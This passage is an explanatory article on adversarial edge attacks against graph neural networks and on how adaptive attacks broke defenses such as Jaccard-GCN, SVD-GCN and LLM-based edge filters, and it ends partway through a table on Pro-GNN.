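# Defenses of graph neural networks against edge attacks, and how adaptive attacks broke them

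## Graph neural networks, edge attacks and the meaning of robustness

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for graphs, which consist of nodes connected by edges. The nodes might be papers and the edges citations, or the nodes might be bank accounts and the edges transfers. A GNN computes an output for each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbors. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, describes GNNs as the default model for relational data and surveys their uses, including recommendation, drug discovery and fraud detection.

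A GNN's prediction for a node depends on the node's neighbors, so an attacker can change it by adding or removing a few edges, without touching the node's features. This takes little effort on the web. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, point to spammers who plant false information in social networks and fraudsters who manipulate online reviews. From 2019 on, many papers proposed GNNs meant to withstand edge attacks. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) reports work from 2022 that built attacks for each of seven popular defenses and found that most of the defenses were hardly more robust than an undefended network.

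### Classifying papers by their citations

The usual task in this field is node classification, and the usual example is a citation graph. Each node is a scientific paper, each edge is a citation, and each paper's class is its subject area. Each paper's feature vector records which words occur in it. The classes of a few papers are known, and the network has to predict the rest.

The standard network for this is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. They ignored the direction of citations, so the adjacency matrix $A$, the table with a 1 where two nodes are linked and a 0 elsewhere, is symmetric. One layer of a GCN computes

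$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

$H^{(l)}$ has one row of numbers per node, and in the first layer these rows are the features $X$. The matrix $\tilde A = A + I$ adds a link from every node to itself, so that the average includes the node's own vector. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each node's number of links, including the self-link. Training sets the weights $W^{(l)}$, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

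For a single node $i$, the layer multiplies the vector of each neighbor $j$, and of $i$ itself, by $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$, where $\tilde d$ is a node's number of links, including its self-link. It adds up the results, then applies the weights and the nonlinearity. The step of combining neighbors' vectors is called message passing or aggregation. Kipf and Welling stacked two layers, so a prediction draws on the features of papers up to two links away. A final softmax function turns the output into class probabilities.

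A small invented example shows what one false edge can do. A single layer's weights reduce each paper's words to one score, positive for the class "theory" and negative for the class "neural networks". Paper $v$ is a theory paper with three neighbors, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each with eight links. The attacker adds an edge from $v$ to $u$, a clear neural networks paper that had two links and now has three.

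| Paper | Score | Weight before | Weight after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $v$ itself | +0.2 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| $a$ | +0.6 | 0.167 | 0.149 |
| $b$ | +0.6 | 0.167 | 0.149 |
| $c$ | −0.3 | 0.167 | 0.149 |
| $u$ (false neighbor) | −1.0 | none | 0.224 |
| Weighted sum for $v$ | | +0.20 | −0.05 |

The sum changes sign, and so the predicted class changes, although the words of $v$ are unchanged. The new edge adds a term of the wrong sign and, by raising the degree of $v$, reduces the weight of every original term. The degree of the added neighbor $u$ also matters. If $u$ had been a much-cited paper with 44 links after the attack, its weight would have been 0.067, the sum would have stayed positive at about +0.11, and the prediction would not have changed.

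Averaging over neighbors makes sense only if neighbors tend to be alike. This property is called homophily, measured here as the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. When the nodes are papers, each uses only a small part of the vocabulary, and two papers on the same subject may have few words in common. Averaging a paper with four neighbors from its own field gives a result closer to the field's typical wording, because the individual differences partly cancel out. When most edges join nodes of different classes (heterophily), the same averaging makes the classes harder to tell apart.

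The gain is large on citation graphs. Kipf and Welling compared their GCN with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that uses node features but not edges. The GCN reached 81.5 percent accuracy on the citation graph Cora and 70.3 percent on Citeseer, while the MLP reached 55.1 and 46.5 percent. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) isolated the effect further by comparing single layers, and found that a fully connected layer reached 53 percent and a GCN layer 71 percent.

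Most work on defenses uses two citation graphs. These are their statistics in the versions that Mujkanovic and colleagues used:

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Word features | Classes | Average degree | Homophily |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora ML | 2,485 | 5,069 | 1,433 | 7 | 4.08 | 0.804 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 3,703 | 6 | 3.48 | 0.736 |

Papers sometimes use the same or similar names for different graphs. Kipf and Welling's Cora has 2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges, while the graph that Zügner and colleagues call Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. Accuracies from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even when the graphs have the same name.

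Both graphs are small and very sparse. Cora ML has about 3.09 million pairs of nodes, of which 5,069 are connected by an edge, so an attacker has about 600 possible insertions for every possible deletion.

### What the attacker may change

An attacker flips entries of the adjacency matrix, changing a 0 to a 1 to add an edge or a 1 to a 0 to delete one. The budget $\Delta$ limits the number of edges flipped. From here on, $\tilde A$ denotes the attacked graph (the tilde no longer marks self-links), and $\Phi(A)$ denotes the set of all graphs within the budget, that is, all $\tilde A$ with $\|\tilde A - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta$. The norm counts changed entries, and the factor 2 is there because each edge occupies two entries.

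In an evasion attack the graph changes after training. The model $f$ has learned its parameters $\theta^*$ from the clean graph, and they stay fixed while the attacker solves

$$\max_{\tilde A \in \Phi(A)} \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A, X),\, y\big), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\, \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A, X),\, y\big).$$

Here $y$ stands for the true classes, $\ell_{\text{train}}$ is the error that training minimizes, and $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ is the error that the attacker wants to make large. The two errors can be different functions.

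In a poisoning attack the graph changes before training, and the formula differs in one symbol:

$$\max_{\tilde A \in \Phi(A)} \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A, X),\, y\big), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\, \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde A, X),\, y\big).$$

In a poisoning attack, the model is trained on $\tilde A$, so its parameters depend on which edges the attacker changes. The attacker's optimization problem therefore includes a full training run, which makes it much harder to solve than the evasion problem.

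The damage can also sit in a different place. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, poisoned their Cora-ML graph by changing as much as 25 percent of the edges and then mixed clean and poisoned parts. A model with weights from the clean graph still reached 83 percent accuracy on the poisoned graph, against 85 percent on the clean one. With weights from the poisoned graph, accuracy was only 52 percent even on the clean graph. Their attack had ruined the training, and the altered edges did little harm to a model that had learned without them. (An attack designed for evasion would of course choose other edges.)

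Whether poisoning or evasion is the realistic attack depends on how people use the model. In transductive learning, the training graph already includes the test nodes with their features and edges, but without their labels. This is the usual setup for citation graphs. A manipulated edge is normally in place when training starts, so the attack is poisoning. In inductive learning, the model sees the test nodes only after training, so evasion is the natural threat. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested every defense against both attacks.

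Attacks can be local or global. A local attack is meant to change the prediction for one chosen node, and its budget is a share of that node's degree. A budget of 70 percent allows up to seven flips for a node with ten neighbors. The single false edge in the example above corresponds to a budget of 33 percent. A global attack is meant to lower accuracy over the whole test set with one set of changes, and its budget is a share of all edges. On Cora ML, a budget of 5 percent allows 253 flips, which can directly change the edges of at most 506 of the 2,485 nodes. The 2022 study tested budgets of up to 200 percent of the degree for local attacks and 15 percent of all edges for global attacks.

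In this threat model, the attacks also don't change the word features, since hardly any of the defenses claims to protect them, and the budget is the only limit on the attacker. Zügner and colleagues had also required the attacked graph to keep nearly the same degree distribution, so that the changes would go unnoticed. Mujkanovic and colleagues dropped this condition. They argue that the degree distribution is one arbitrary property among many, and Zügner and Günnemann had found that enforcing it barely weakens an attack.

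### Nettack, Metattack and PGD

Nettack, the method of Zügner and colleagues, is a local attack. It works on a surrogate, a two-layer GCN without the nonlinearity between its layers, whose class scores reduce to $\hat A^2 X W$, where $\hat A$ is the normalized adjacency matrix. Because this model is linear, Nettack can quickly compute the exact effect of every allowed flip on the target's scores. It makes the flip that most favors a wrong class over the right one, and repeats until it has used up the budget. Zügner and colleagues allowed $d+2$ changes, to edges or words, for a target with $d$ neighbors, and then trained an ordinary GCN on the result. The share of targets it classified correctly fell from 90 to 1 percent on Cora-ML. Adding random edges to papers of other classes left 61 percent correct. A weaker variant of Nettack, which could make changes only at five of the target's neighbors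 and not at the target itself, left 67 percent correct.

Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann, is a global poisoning attack. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, like the learning rate, and computes the gradient of the error after training with respect to each entry by backpropagating through all the training steps of a surrogate model. It then adds or removes the edge that the gradient indicates would do the most damage, retrains the surrogate from scratch and repeats. The attacker does not know the test labels, so the strongest version uses the surrogate's own predictions in their place. With 5 percent of the edges changed, the GCN's error on Cora-ML rose from 16.6 to 24.5 percent, and on Citeseer the GCN did worse than a classifier that ignores the graph. Of all the changes on Cora-ML, 71.4 percent were new edges between papers of different classes. However, a baseline that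 used all the true labels to randomly remove edges within classes and add edges between them raised the error to only 18.0 percent, so that pattern alone does not explain the damage.

Both methods are greedy and never take back a flip. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) brought to edge attacks in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, can reverse earlier choices. It relaxes the problem by giving each possible flip a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, so the model's error has a gradient with respect to all flips at once. The attacker moves the numbers a small step in the direction that raises the error. The numbers may then lie outside the range from 0 to 1 or add up to more than the budget, so a projection moves them to the nearest permitted values. It first cuts every number off at 0 and 1. If the sum is still too large,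 it returns to the values before the cutoff, subtracts the same amount $\mu$ from each, and cuts off again, with $\mu$ chosen so that the sum equals the budget. Suppose three candidates stand at 1.2, 0.7 and 0.3 and the budget is one flip. Cutting off gives 1, 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 2. With $\mu = 0.45$ they become 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which add up to 1.

After the last step, PGD has to turn its numbers back into a real graph. It treats them as probabilities, draws many random sets of flips and keeps the most damaging set within the budget. The attack can lose strength here, because a model that makes errors on a graph with fractional edges may classify the same nodes correctly on every sampled graph. The method also needs a number for each pair of nodes, about 3.09 million on Cora ML, and this count grows with the square of the number of nodes. Xu and colleagues adapted PGD to poisoning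 by alternating between steps on the edges and steps on the model's weights. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, this is weaker than finding an evasion attack and training the model on the resulting graph.

### Attacking the model or a stand-in

Any of these methods, including PGD, can be used for a non-adaptive or an adaptive attack, depending on which model the attacker runs it on. In a non-adaptive attack, also called a transfer attack, the attacker computes the flips on another model, usually an undefended GCN, and then feeds the altered graph to the defended model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker computes the flips on the defended model itself, with full knowledge of its parameters, its data and every protective step.

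A defense might delete every edge between papers with no words in common. A non-adaptive attacker may use most of the budget on edges that the defense then deletes, which makes the defense look strong. An adaptive attacker instead links the target to papers of another class that share a word or two with it, so the defense keeps those edges.

A good result against a transfer attack shows only that the defense suppresses the particular changes that happen to hurt a GCN. Someone who wants to rely on the defense needs to know how it performs against the worst changes within the budget, so the attacker in the test must be able to search for them. Mujkanovic and colleagues grant that transfer attacks still matter for security, because a real attacker may know less about the defense.

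### What an attack can prove

The quantity of interest is the accuracy on the worst graph within the budget. Nobody can compute it by trial. The number of ways to choose 253 flips on Cora ML has more than 1,100 digits. What researchers can do is close in on it from both sides:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \min_{\tilde A \in \Phi(A)} \text{accuracy}(\tilde A) \;\le\; \text{accuracy under any attack found}.$$

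An attack finds one graph on which the model does badly, and the worst graph within the budget is at least as bad, so every attack gives an upper bound on robustness. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no change within the budget can alter a given prediction. In most papers, "robust accuracy" means the upper bound, the accuracy under the strongest attack found so far. It drops whenever someone finds a stronger attack, even though the model has not changed. A successful attack therefore shows that a defense is not robust, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker did not try hard enough.

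A defended GNN should also be more accurate than an MLP, which never reads the edges. Edge attacks cannot affect the MLP, so its accuracy is the same at every attack budget, and a user whose GNN falls below that accuracy would do better to discard the edges. A defense has less accuracy to protect on graphs where the GNN's lead over the MLP is small. In Kipf and Welling's figures, the GCN led the MLP by 26 points on Cora but by less than 8 on Pubmed, a larger citation graph (79.0 against 71.4 percent).

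Mujkanovic and colleagues built the floor into their measure for global attacks. They plot accuracy under the strongest attack, $c(b)$, against the budget $b$ and take the area between this curve and the MLP's accuracy $a_{\text{MLP}}$, up to the budget $b_0$ where the two meet:

$$\text{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\, db.$$

They scale the result so that 0 percent corresponds to the MLP's accuracy and 100 percent to perfect accuracy. A defense cannot score well by sacrificing accuracy on the clean graph, because its curve would then start near 0 percent. The MLP works as a baseline only if the attacker leaves the features unchanged. For attacks on the features, they suggest using label propagation instead, which passes the known labels along the edges without using the features.

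## Cleaning the graph before training: Jaccard edge pruning and low-rank approximation

The simplest defenses leave the GCN as it is and repair the graph before training. Two of the seven defenses in the 2022 study work this way. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between papers with too few words in common. SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation that keeps only its strongest patterns. In both cases, the researchers found a property that distinguished the changes made by existing attacks from ordinary edges, and built a filter for it.

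### Jaccard-GCN

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, started from the more general idea of letting the network learn a weight for every edge. They ran Nettack against one paper that a GCN had classified correctly with high confidence. After the attack, the ordinary GCN misclassified the paper with a confidence of 0.998, while a GCN with trainable edge weights classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.912. The second GCN had learned low weights for most of the edges between the target and papers that shared no words with it, all of which came from the attack. Wu and colleagues concluded that a fixed rule could do the same job without extra parameters.

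Their rule uses the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words that two papers share by the number of words that occur in at least one of them:

$$J_{uv} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}.$$

$M_{11}$ counts the words found in both papers, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count the words found in only one. Suppose one paper contains "graph", "node", "edge" and "cluster", and another contains "graph", "node", "kernel" and "margin". They share two words and contain six distinct words in total, so the score is 2/6, or about 0.33. Words missing from both papers don't count, because including them would make almost any two papers look alike.

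The defense deletes every edge whose score is at or below a threshold $\epsilon$ and trains a GCN on the remaining graph. Wu and colleagues used a threshold of zero, so they removed only edges between papers with no words in common. The filter needs one pass over the edges and added less than eight seconds to training.

In one of their examples, node 200 in the Cora-ML graph has three neighbors. Nettack deleted its edge to node 1582, with which it had a similarity of 0.113, and added edges to nodes 350 and 1762, with which it shares no words. The filter removes both added edges but can't restore the deleted one.

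Wu and colleagues tested the defense on 40 target nodes per graph: the 10 that the GCN classified most confidently, the 10 with the lowest scores, and 20 chosen at random. They retrained the model after each attack, so these were poisoning attacks. Besides Nettack, they used two gradient methods borrowed from image classification. FGSM follows the gradient of the loss, and JSMA follows the gradient of the class scores. Their own attack, IG-JSMA, averages the gradient over many steps between 0 and 1, because the gradient at 0 measures the effect of a tiny change in an edge and may poorly predict the effect of a complete flip.

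| Attack | Cora-ML, GCN | Cora-ML, with filter | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, with filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 2.5% | 62.5% | 2.5% | 82.5% |
| JSMA | 0% | 77.5% | 5% | 77.5% |
| Nettack | 2.5% | 60% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| IG-JSMA | 0% | 75% | 2.5% | 80% |

The numbers are the shares of target nodes classified correctly. The filter barely changed accuracy on clean graphs, from 80.9 to 80.7 percent on Cora-ML and from 69.5 to 69.6 percent on Citeseer, although Wu and colleagues left out some low-scoring runs as outliers.

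Jaccard pruning also appeared to work against global attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review with its own experiments, ran Metattack with up to 25 percent of the edges changed. On one graph, the GCN's accuracy fell from 74.5 to 44.3 percent, while Jaccard-GCN's fell only from 74.8 to 72.5 percent. On another graph the filter helped less, but Jaccard-GCN still had 64.6 percent accuracy, compared with 38.4 percent for the GCN.

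Wu and colleagues took the similar results for all four attacks as some evidence that their defense doesn't depend on the attack, because the attacks all target similar kinds of edges and the filter removes those edges. But the attacks had been aimed at a GCN without the filter, so they were transfer attacks.

### One shared word is enough

An adaptive attacker adds only edges that the filter keeps. With a threshold of zero, which Mujkanovic and colleagues also used, the filter keeps any edge between two nodes that share at least one word.

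Such pairs are easy to find. If each paper in Cora ML used 20 of the 1,433 words, drawn at random, about a quarter of all pairs would share at least one word, leaving around 600 possible neighbors for each target. In real papers, common words make overlaps more frequent. An attacker with a budget of 100 percent needs at most four suitable papers from these hundreds to attack a paper with four neighbors.

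The standard attacks need very little modification. If the attacker treats the filter as part of the model, adding an edge with a score of zero doesn't change the output, so the edge's gradient is zero and PGD uses none of its budget on it. For Nettack, Mujkanovic and colleagues restricted the candidates to edges that survive the filter. They had a first working attack after about half an hour.

A higher threshold would leave the attacker fewer candidates, but it would also delete more genuine edges. For example, Nettack removed the edge between nodes 200 and 1582 because the two papers were similar, yet their Jaccard score was only 0.113. For two papers with 50 words each, this corresponds to roughly 10 shared words (10/90 = 0.111). With a threshold of 0.12, the defense itself would delete this edge, which is the change the attacker wanted.

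The filter would still be useful if the edges that pass it were less harmful, for example because papers with shared words usually belong to the same class. Mujkanovic and colleagues checked this in the node pairs whose edges their strongest attacks flipped. The share of same-class pairs was no higher for Jaccard-GCN than for the undefended GCN. The attacker had to choose pairs of papers with some words in common, but could still choose pairs from different classes.

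Both citation graphs are small, so Mujkanovic and colleagues also tried the idea on arXiv, a citation graph with about 169,000 papers. Its features are continuous numbers, so shared words can't be counted. They instead built Cosine-GCN, which deletes edges between nodes with a low cosine similarity (the dot product of the two feature vectors divided by the product of their lengths). The graph has about 14 billion pairs of nodes, too many for ordinary PGD, so their attack worked on a changing random selection of one million pairs at a time. Cosine-GCN gained some robustness against a non-adaptive attack but did slightly worse than the plain GCN against the adaptive attack. This was a single run with one random seed, so the small deficit could be chance.

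### SVD-GCN and the spectrum of an attack

SVD-GCN ignores the words when it looks for suspicious edges and uses the structure of the graph instead. Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, based it on the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

$$A = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad A_r = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

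Each pattern $u_i v_i^\top$ is a matrix of rank 1, so its rows are all multiples of one another. The singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the pattern's strength, and the patterns are sorted from strongest to weakest. The rank-$r$ approximation $A_r$ keeps the first $r$ patterns and drops the rest. No other matrix of rank $r$ is closer to $A$ when distance is measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. The entries of $A_r$ are generally no longer just zeros and ones. Most are fractions, and the GCN uses them as edge weights.

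In a small example graph, one much-cited paper has nine neighbors with no other links, two more papers link only to each other, and a few papers have no links at all. The adjacency matrix has singular values 3 and 3 (the square root of nine, twice) from the much-cited paper and its neighbors, and 1 and 1 from the separate pair. With $r = 2$, the approximation keeps only the two largest values, so it reproduces the much-cited paper's links exactly and erases the edge between the pair.

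Entezari and colleagues argued that when Nettack attacks a single node, it touches few other nodes, so its changes should appear mainly in the graph's weak patterns, which correspond to small singular values. They compared the singular values of graphs before and after Nettack and found that the large ones hardly changed, while the small ones differed.

They also gave a quantitative argument. If Nettack's $d+2$ changes for a target with $d$ neighbors are all edges at the target, the matrix of changes $\delta A$ is itself a star, and its largest singular value is $\sqrt{d+2}$. For a target with seven neighbors this is 3. The approximation should remove the attack if

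$$\sigma_r > \sqrt{d+2}.$$

For $r = 10$, they estimated that fewer than 0.4 percent of the nodes in each of their three graphs have too high a degree to meet this condition.

This argument assumes that the singular values of the attacked graph are those of the clean graph and those of the attack, combined in one list. That is correct only if the singular vectors of the attack are perpendicular to those of the clean graph. An attack that extends one of the graph's strong patterns becomes part of that pattern. In the tiny graph, the approximation erases a new edge between two of the unlinked papers. But if the attacker links one of those papers to the hub, the hub has ten neighbors, the star's singular values are about 3.16, and the approximation keeps the new edge in full.

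Entezari and colleagues tested ranks of 5, 10, 15 and 50 and got the best results with 10. Their version of Nettack changed both edges and words, so they applied the approximation to the word features too. They then retrained the GCN on the result. To test whether an attacker could succeed by aiming at the strong patterns, they built an attack called LowBlow. It decomposes Nettack's matrix of changes $\delta A$, replaces some of its leading singular values and vectors with those of the clean graph, and adds the result to $A$. The table gives the percentages of target nodes classified correctly, with a rank of 10 for SVD-GCN.

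| | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, SVD-GCN | Cora-ML, GCN | Cora-ML, SVD-GCN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 83 | 80 | 82 | 76 |
| Nettack | 2 | 64 | 1 | 59 |
| LowBlow | 5 | 31 | 6 | 35 |

LowBlow roughly halved the accuracy that SVD-GCN had kept under Nettack. Entezari and colleagues still concluded that the defense works against any unnoticeable attack. A statistical test showed that LowBlow changes the graph's degree distribution. When they allowed only changes that preserve this distribution, the attack again affected mainly the small singular values, which the approximation discards.

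Entezari and colleagues deserve credit for trying to break their own defense, which hardly anyone else in the field did at the time. But their attack, LowBlow, produces a dense matrix of fractions instead of a graph with a few flipped edges, so it far exceeds the attack budget. It also doesn't search for edges that would survive the approximation and change the prediction. LowBlow fails when it is restricted to preserve the degree distribution, but a better search might still find other attacks that work. Mujkanovic and colleagues also object that, in practice, it's unclear how a defender could notice an unusual spectrum without knowing the clean graph or what spectrum to expect.

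### Attacking through the approximation

Running PGD on SVD-GCN with gradients computed through the decomposition works badly as an adaptive attack, because changing a single edge can change the singular vectors a great deal. The derivatives of these vectors involve division by differences between singular values, so they become enormous when two values nearly coincide. Nettack doesn't use these gradients, but it wastes its budget on edges that the approximation removes.

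Mujkanovic and colleagues got around the decomposition by estimating in advance how much of each new edge would survive it. They thought of each row of $A$ as a point in a space with one dimension per node. The approximation projects these points onto the subspace spanned by the $r$ leading singular vectors $v_k$, and the matrix for this projection is

$$P = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^\top.$$

An added edge between $i$ and $j$ moves the point for $i$ by one unit along dimension $j$, and the point for $j$ by one unit along dimension $i$. After projection, the part of a move along dimension $j$ that still points along dimension $j$ is the diagonal entry $P_{jj}$. This number lies between 0, where the move disappears, and 1, where it survives completely. Averaging the values for the two endpoints gives the edge a weight:

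$$W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}.$$

If $P_{ii} = 0.9$ and $P_{jj} = 0.05$, the weight is 0.475, so the attacker expects a little under half of the new edge to survive. If both values are 0.05, the weight is only 0.05.

(Mujkanovic and colleagues call the vectors eigenvectors because they take $A$ to be positive semi-definite. An adjacency matrix with zeros on its diagonal has a negative eigenvalue as soon as the graph has one edge, so "singular vectors" is the right term. The construction works the same way.)

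The attacker can now replace the low-rank approximation, LRA, with a simpler expression:

$$\text{LRA}(A + \delta A) \;\approx\; \text{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W.$$

The symbol $\circ$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. The attacker computes $\text{LRA}(A)$ and $W$ once, from the clean graph, and holds them fixed. Only $\delta A$ varies, and it enters through a simple multiplication, so its gradients are stable. Mujkanovic and colleagues also used the weights in other attacks. They added $\log W_{ij}$ to Nettack's score for each edge, which lowers the score by about 0.74 for a weight of 0.475 and by about 3 for a weight of 0.05. In a brute-force local attack, which tries every single flip near the target, they skipped edges with weights below 0.2. They used the simplified expression only to choose which edges to flip, then measured accuracy on SVD-GCN with the full decomposition.

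The simplification assumes that the leading singular vectors keep roughly the same direction after the attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that this holds in practice, and they expected a change along the strong patterns to reinforce those patterns. This happens in the tiny graph. The hub has a diagonal entry of 1 and an unlinked paper has 0, so a new edge between them gets a weight of 0.5, although the real approximation keeps the whole edge. An edge between two unlinked papers correctly gets a weight of 0. The weights underestimate the edge to the hub but still rank the two edges correctly, which is what the attacker needs.

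Few nodes can have a large diagonal entry, because the diagonal entries of $P$ always add up to $r$. Mujkanovic and colleagues used a rank of 50 in their tests. On Cora ML, which has 2,485 nodes, this makes the average entry 0.02, and at most 55 nodes can reach 0.9. The nodes with large entries are mostly those with many neighbors. A node and its $d$ neighbors form something close to a star, with a singular value near $\sqrt d$, so well-connected nodes dominate the leading patterns, and new edges to them pass the filter.

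The attacked edges fit this explanation. Global attacks on most models tended to flip edges between nodes of below-average degree. A GCN gives high-degree neighbors little weight, so they are usually poor false neighbors. Attacks on SVD-GCN instead connected nodes of very high degree, which also lay near the center of the graph.

Changing 2 percent of the edges, or about 100 edges on Cora ML, reduced the accuracy of SVD-GCN to below 24 percent, far lower than that of the undefended GCN. Even the fast gradient attack, which computes the gradient once and flips all the highest-ranked edges together, was strong against SVD-GCN, though it was weak against every other defense. Mujkanovic and colleagues suspect that SVD-GCN is especially sensitive to changes at high-degree nodes. This is plausible because such changes alter the leading patterns that the defense uses to rebuild the connections of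 many other nodes. The first version of their attack on SVD-GCN took three days of work, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN.

They then compared singular values before and after global attacks with a budget of 7.5 percent. Attacks on SVD-GCN changed the large singular values more, and the small ones less, than attacks on an undefended GCN did, so more of the change survived the filter. But some effective attacks on the undefended GCN also changed the large singular values. The observation behind SVD-GCN, that attacks mainly change the small singular values, therefore holds for Nettack but not for edge attacks in general.

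Researchers have nevertheless kept using the low-rank idea. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) still starts from the claim that Nettack and Metattack leave the large singular values undisturbed. Pro-GNN, another of the seven defenses, uses low rank as a penalty during training.

### Newer filters, and who has attacked them

*Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (Wang, 2025) scores edges by how strongly a trained GNN distorts distances around them, then deletes the highest-scoring ones. After training the GNN, the method builds a second graph by linking each node to its nearest neighbors in the GNN's hidden layer. It then finds the directions in which this graph differs most from the original, and gives a high "Spade score" to edges whose endpoints lie far apart along those directions.

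Wang removed 20 percent of Citeseer's edges and tested a GCN with up to 678 false edges, about 15 percent of the original number of edges.

| False edges added | Original graph | Pruned graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.4% | 66.2% |
| 5% | 67.6% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| About 15% | 66.2% | 66.3% |

Wang interprets the steady values in the right-hand column as robustness. But the pruned graph scored 2.2 points lower before any attack and came out ahead only at the maximum strength, by 0.1 points. The attack was also not adaptive. It linked correctly classified papers to similar papers of other classes, using a GCN trained on the unpruned graph to measure similarity. Wang added the same edges to both graphs after pruning, so the Spade filter was never applied to the false edges.

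Large language models can improve the filter in a different way, by comparing what two papers are about instead of counting shared words. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) uses a language model to convert each node's text into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and deletes edges whose endpoints have a cosine similarity below a threshold. Under global attacks on Pubmed and Tape-arxiv23, a newer citation graph, this raised accuracy well above that of the undefended models, and in some cases above their accuracy on the clean graph. The description of this test includes no attack that took the filter into account. The method applies the same rule as Cosine-GCN to better features, and an attacker who has the embeddings can compute every similarity as easily as the defender can. Better embeddings may leave fewer harmful edges above the threshold,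 but measuring how many remain would require an attack restricted to those edges.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, ask a language model for a verdict on each edge. Their method, LLM4RGNN, has three steps:

- GPT-4 reads the texts of two linked nodes and rates their relevance from 1 to 6, with a short explanation. Zhang and colleagues collected such ratings for 26,518 edges, many of them from graphs altered by Metattack, Nettack and a third attack. They used the ratings to train a smaller model, Mistral-7B, to do the same job. (They estimated that having GPT-4 rate every possible edge in Pubmed would cost about 9.7 million dollars.)
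- The smaller model rates the edges of a new graph, and the method deletes those with low ratings.
- A small network learns from these ratings to find missing edges between closely related nodes, and the method adds them. This can make up for edges that the attacker deleted, which Jaccard-GCN can't do.

On Pubmed, with Metattack changing 10 percent of the edges, a plain GCN reached 67.5 percent accuracy and a GCN with LLM4RGNN reached 85.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues also ran an adaptive test, which is still unusual. They assumed the attacker has access to the trained Mistral-7B and adds only edges that the model rates 4 or higher, so the filter keeps them. With 10 percent of the edges changed, LLM4RGNN reached 84.8 percent.

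The same test gives a reason for caution, because the plain GCN also reached 81.5 percent under this attack. That is about 4 points below its original 85.6 percent, whereas Metattack had lowered it by 18. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to highly rated edges doing less harm. They may be right, and a filter that leaves the attacker with only mild edges would be a success. But a weak search among the permitted edges would produce the same numbers, and Jaccard-GCN also looked safe until someone searched properly among the edges it keeps.

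A stronger test would search for the most damaging edges among those rated 4 or higher and account for the added edges. For a global attack this would take a lot of compute, since Pubmed has about 194 million pairs of nodes and each rating requires a run of the language model. A local attack would take much less, because a single chosen paper has fewer than 20,000 candidate edges, and the attacker could first rank them by how much they harm an ordinary GCN and get ratings only for those at the top of the list.

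## Learning a cleaner graph during training: Pro-GNN

A filter such as Jaccard-GCN deletes edges before the GCN is trained, so training can't correct a wrong deletion. In *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020) proposed Pro-GNN, which cleans the graph during training by learning the adjacency matrix along with the network's weights.

Pro-GNN is based on measurements of how Metattack changes a graph. The attack enlarged the singular values of the adjacency matrix and quickly raised its rank (the number of singular values above zero). Deleting the attack's edges lowered the rank faster than deleting ordinary ones. The attack also tended to link nodes with very different features. Pro-GNN therefore searches for a low-rank adjacency matrix that has few edges, links nodes with similar features, and stays close to the graph the defender received.

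### The objective

The learned matrix $S$ is symmetric and has entries between 0 and 1, which the GCN uses as edge weights. Here $A$ is the graph as the defender receives it, possibly with false edges already in it. Pro-GNN solves

$$\min_{S,\,\theta}\;\; \gamma\,\ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(S,X),y\big) + \|A-S\|_F^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2 + \beta\|S\|_* + \alpha\|S\|_1 .$$

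The vector $x_i$ holds the features of node $i$, and $d_i$ is the node's degree in the learned graph. The factors $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms.

| Term | What it penalizes | Assumption about clean graphs |
| --- | --- | --- |
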